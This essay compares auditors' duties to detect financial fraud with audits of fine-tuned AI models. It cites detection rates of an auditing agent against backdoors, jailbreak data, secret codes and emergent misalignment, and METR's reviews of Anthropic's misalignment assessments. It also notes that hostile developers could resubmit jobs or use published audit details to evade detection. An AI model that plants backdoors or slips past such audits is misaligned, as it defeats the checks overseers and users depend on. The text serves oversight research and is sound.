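Auditors say preventing and detecting fraud is mainly the job of a company's managers and board, who run the company and control its safeguards. An auditor visits for part of the year, tests some of the evidence and gives only reasonable assurance. If auditors had to guarantee there was no fraud, they would have to investigate every client as a suspect, and honest companies would have to pay for those investigations.

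Critics reply that the profession defines its duty narrowly to limit its liability, and there is some evidence for this. Accounting firms objected to removing the rule that let auditors accept records as genuine, partly because courts might read the deletion as creating a new duty. A 2015 Dutch survey concluded that auditors try to minimise their own risks when asked to report more. In a survey in Barbados, auditors said managers were responsible for detecting fraud, but managers and users of the accounts disagreed.

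Audit firms still have good reason to worry about liability. US judges surveyed in 1991 expected auditors to search actively for fraud, so a firm could reasonably fear that a court would hold it to a stricter duty than its own profession does. Auditors can misunderstand their duties too. A German study from 2014 found that people overestimated what auditors must do, and that auditors were not fully aware of their responsibilities.

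The disagreement depends largely on how much more fraud auditors could find at a price investors would accept. The threefold rise in exposed fraud among Arthur Andersen's former clients suggests that auditors can find much more than they usually do, so the profession can't dismiss all of the public's expectations as unreasonable. But this evidence doesn't include the cost of the extra work.

### How the duty has widened

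Finding theft was once the main purpose of an audit, according to Quick. Auditors later concentrated on whether the accounts as a whole were fair, but after repeated scandals regulators gradually widened the duty to detect fraud again. In the US, a 1988 standard required auditors to design the audit to give reasonable assurance of detecting material "irregularities", which included fraud. A 1997 standard required them to assess the risk of fraud specifically. A 2002 standard, issued after Enron, added the team brainstorming session.

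The latest step is ISA 240 (Revised), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB (2025) presented it as a response to worldwide scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud. The IAASB's fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, lists the changes.

Auditors will have to do more to assess the risk of fraud. They must learn how the company's whistleblower programme works, which is sensible because tips expose many workplace frauds. They must already presume a risk of fraud in reported sales, and the revised standard emphasises that they can set this presumption aside only in limited circumstances. They must also design their tests without a bias towards evidence that supports or contradicts the managers. Before finishing, they must reconsider their assessment of fraud risk and whether they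 have enough evidence.

An auditor who finds or suspects fraud must understand every instance of it, and can then set an instance aside only if it is "clearly inconsequential". The lead partner is responsible for deciding how the fraud affects the audit. These requirements could help auditors deal with the plausible excuses described earlier, because an auditor can't just correct one figure without considering what else the fraud involves.

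Audit reports for listed companies already have a section on "key audit matters", the issues that needed most of the auditor's attention. The revised standard steers auditors to include fraud-related matters there, because users of accounts have said they want to know about them. For example, an auditor might explain in the report that sales close to the year-end carried a risk of fraud, and describe how they tested those sales.

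Managers and the board still have primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud, and the auditor still gives only reasonable assurance. However, the IAASB now describes the auditor's duties before the managers' and separately from the limits of an audit. It adds that those limits do not justify accepting less than persuasive evidence. In Porter's terms, the revision mainly addresses deficient standards, and an investor who wants a guarantee still won't get one.

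The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), revised its version in March 2026 and published it on 30 April, according to the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240* page. It applies to periods starting from the same date as the international standard. The first calendar-year accounts audited under either version will be for 2027, and most auditors will report on those in 2028, so nobody can yet say whether the changes help.

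### Whether stricter duties and longer reports narrow the gap

Earlier reforms have a discouraging record. ACCA, an international accountancy body, says the expectation gap doesn't seem to have narrowed since people first used the term, partly because the public expects more as auditors become able to do more. But Quick describes past regulation as partly successful. Porter's repeated surveys fit Quick's description better, since the gap narrowed in one country and grew slightly in another.

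ACCA divides the gap differently from Porter. Its "knowledge gap" arises when people misunderstand what auditors do, its "performance gap" when auditors don't follow the rules, and its "evolution gap" when the rules don't yet meet people's demands. ACCA recommends addressing these separately, because people who misunderstand an audit may press for changes to parts that already work. This advice is useful, but by calling the third gap "evolution", ACCA avoids Porter's harder question of which demands are reasonable.

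Standard-setters have also tried longer audit reports that explain what auditors do. In 1991 Hatherly, Innes and Brown tested one on British MBA students. It changed the students' views but also raised their expectations about matters it did not mention. The researchers thought this halo effect might even widen the gap. In their larger 1997 study, a longer report reduced the gap without creating new gaps, although some of the readers' views moved further from the auditors'. In an Australian study, new wording removed some differences between auditors' and users' views but created others.

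Key audit matters may have similar problems. Research on them often finds no significant effect on investors' decisions, according to Quick, and some readers may mistake them for a qualified opinion. Teaching people about auditing works better, at least with students, but standard-setters can't teach millions of investors. A study in Bangladesh found that auditing education reduced the gap overall, but that lessons about accounting scandals gave students some unreasonable expectations.

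### A fine-tuned model that passes

Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a model to advise its customers. The provider's auditing agent passes the model, and the company announces that its assistant has "passed an independent safety audit". Customers may infer that the assistant gives correct visa advice and protects their passport details. The agent checked neither, because it was looking for harmful behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. In a 2012 US study, many professional and amateur investors made the same kind of mistake, believing that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements when they hadn't.

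Customers who are told only that a model passed may also infer that the agent found nothing seriously wrong, which could be false. In the 2025 experiment, one audit gave the insecure-code model a score of 8, which the agent's instructions defined as high risk, but the model would still have passed at the cut-off of 9.

In Porter's terms, the standard was deficient, because the agent did its work but the provider's rule did not take the result into account. A customer who expects proof that no prompt could make the model do harm has an unreasonable expectation, since nobody can try every prompt. Deficient performance is harder to identify, because the agent in the 2025 experiment could choose its own tools and decide when to stop. It would have broken no rule even if it had never questioned the model.

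The critics' complaint about accountants is more serious for AI audits because a provider can write its own procedure, while the law and outside boards determine much of what a financial auditor must do. The vaguer the provider's procedure is, the fewer steps an agent can be faulted for skipping. Publishing the minimum steps for every audit, such as running the benchmark with any unusual system prompt found in the training data, would at least let outsiders tell a weak procedure from a badly performed one.

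### Two sentences instead of "safe"

A provider has one advantage over an accounting firm when it reports a result. It can plant harmful jobs and measure its agent's detection rate, whereas no accountant can put a number on reasonable assurance. With the rates from the 2025 experiment, a provider could write this:

> An auditing agent checked whether fine-tuning had added harmful behaviour to this model, using the whole training dataset and the original model. It scored the risk below the level at which we block a release. In 260 test audits of 13 models, the same agent and cut-off caught 56% of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. The harmful jobs covered jailbreak prompts, secret codes, a few harmful examples in a large dataset, emergent misalignment, a backdoor and subliminal learning.

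Someone who reads "safe" may think that the chance of harm is close to zero. The longer result lets a reader work out how much the audit reduced it. With $b$, $d$ and $f$ again standing for the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{harmless} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{1-d}{1-f} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

With a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the first fraction is 0.44, so a pass cuts the odds that a model is harmful by a little over half. The table shows how many harmful models would remain among 10,000 that passed. The middle column uses the plain benchmark from the same experiment, which detected 19.4% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate.

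| Harmful jobs submitted | Without an audit | After the plain benchmark | After the agent with all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 830 | 469 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 82 | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

If harmful jobs are rare, most models that pass the audit are harmless, but so are most models that were never audited. In the bottom row, a provider could call its models "99.96% safe" and be almost as accurate if it had never run the agent. A fair report of the result therefore has to include the detection rate.

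The false positive rate hardly affects the meaning of a pass. Raising it from 1% to 5.4%, the top of its confidence interval, changes the fraction only from 0.44 to 0.46. The false positive rate matters much more to a developer whose job the agent flagged. Uncertainty in the detection rate has a larger effect on the meaning of a pass. Detection rates from 48% to 64% give fractions from 0.53 to 0.36, and that detection range is too narrow because the test used so few models.

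The list of attacks matters because an agent's detection rate can be much lower for some attacks than its average. If an agent flags one kind of attack no more often than it flags harmless jobs, a pass is no evidence that the job is free of that attack. A pass is also weaker evidence if a hostile developer can keep submitting versions until one gets through, so the provider could also report how many earlier versions failed.

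By the same formula, if auditors exposed one fraud in ten and never suspected an honest company, a clean opinion would lower a 10% chance of fraud only to about 9%. Investors get more from an audit than this, because it also catches honest errors and may lead managers to remove false figures before publication.

More detail may not correct every mistaken inference. The halo effect in the MBA experiment suggests that people who read the longer result would estimate the chance of harm better than people who read "safe", but would be just as likely to assume that the agent had checked the visa advice. With about 170 people reading each version, an experiment could reliably detect a drop from 50% to 35% in the share who assume this. A drop that large would mean that telling readers what the agent checked also corrects their beliefs about what it didn't check. Otherwise, the provider might need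 to list the most common things that the agent did not check.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can agree with a conclusion while doubting the evidence for it, and a simple "pass" doesn't show that doubt. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion of a safety assessment of a company's own models but doubted the evidence. That assessment was broader than an audit of one fine-tuning job.

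Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Two of the argument's eight claims were that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing, and that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment was very unlikely.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them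 to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing affects how long people should rely on its conclusion. If the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm, a more capable model could make the conclusion wrong even if Anthropic's safety work stayed the same. Someone who heard only that METR agreed would not know this. In a financial audit, an auditor whose evidence fell this far short could not give a clean opinion, however plausible the accounts seemed, and might have to give no opinion at all.

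Jurkovic and colleagues also published the terms of their review. It was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. These terms matter when judging reviews as a group. If companies block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set, just as fraud statistics understate fraud because they leave out the cases nobody found.

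METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Readers did not get more evidence when the reviewer got more access. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe the important evidence it had to leave out. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, dated 4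 December. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report because it could help other AI developers, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Providers that audit fine-tuning jobs face a similar trade-off, because details that let users check an audit can also help a hostile developer evade the next one. Publishing detection rates for broad classes of attack reveals less than publishing the agent's full instructions or its reasons for passing a job.

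In one respect, readers learn more from METR's reviews than from a financial audit. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2026). One covered the report as METR first received it, which is the version METR recommended to readers, and the other took account of expected changes. When a financial auditor persuades managers to correct a figure, investors normally see only the corrected accounts.

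### Levels of assurance and legal duties

Accountants sell more than one level of assurance. For a company's half-year figures they often give limited assurance, which involves mainly questions and comparisons instead of detailed testing. They then report that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. Readers can tell from that wording that the accountant did less, but not how much a less thorough check would miss.

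Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed something similar for AI companies in January 2026. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" run from audits of a system over a limited time to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Such levels would help users distinguish a brief document review from an investigation with access to a company's systems.

An auditor also needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature when the risk is that humans lose control of AI. No settled methods exist for measuring that risk, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Fine-tuning audits are easier to grade because their question is narrower and researchers can plant known cases. A provider could attach a measured detection rate to each level of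 audit, such as 19% for the plain benchmark and 56% for the agent with all its tools, so that a higher level would have to catch more.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models and test them adversarially. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. Neither law requires an independent auditor to examine each fine-tuned model.

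A business that fine-tunes someone else's model will usually fall outside the EU duty as well. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, it generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on the ten examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards took far less than that.
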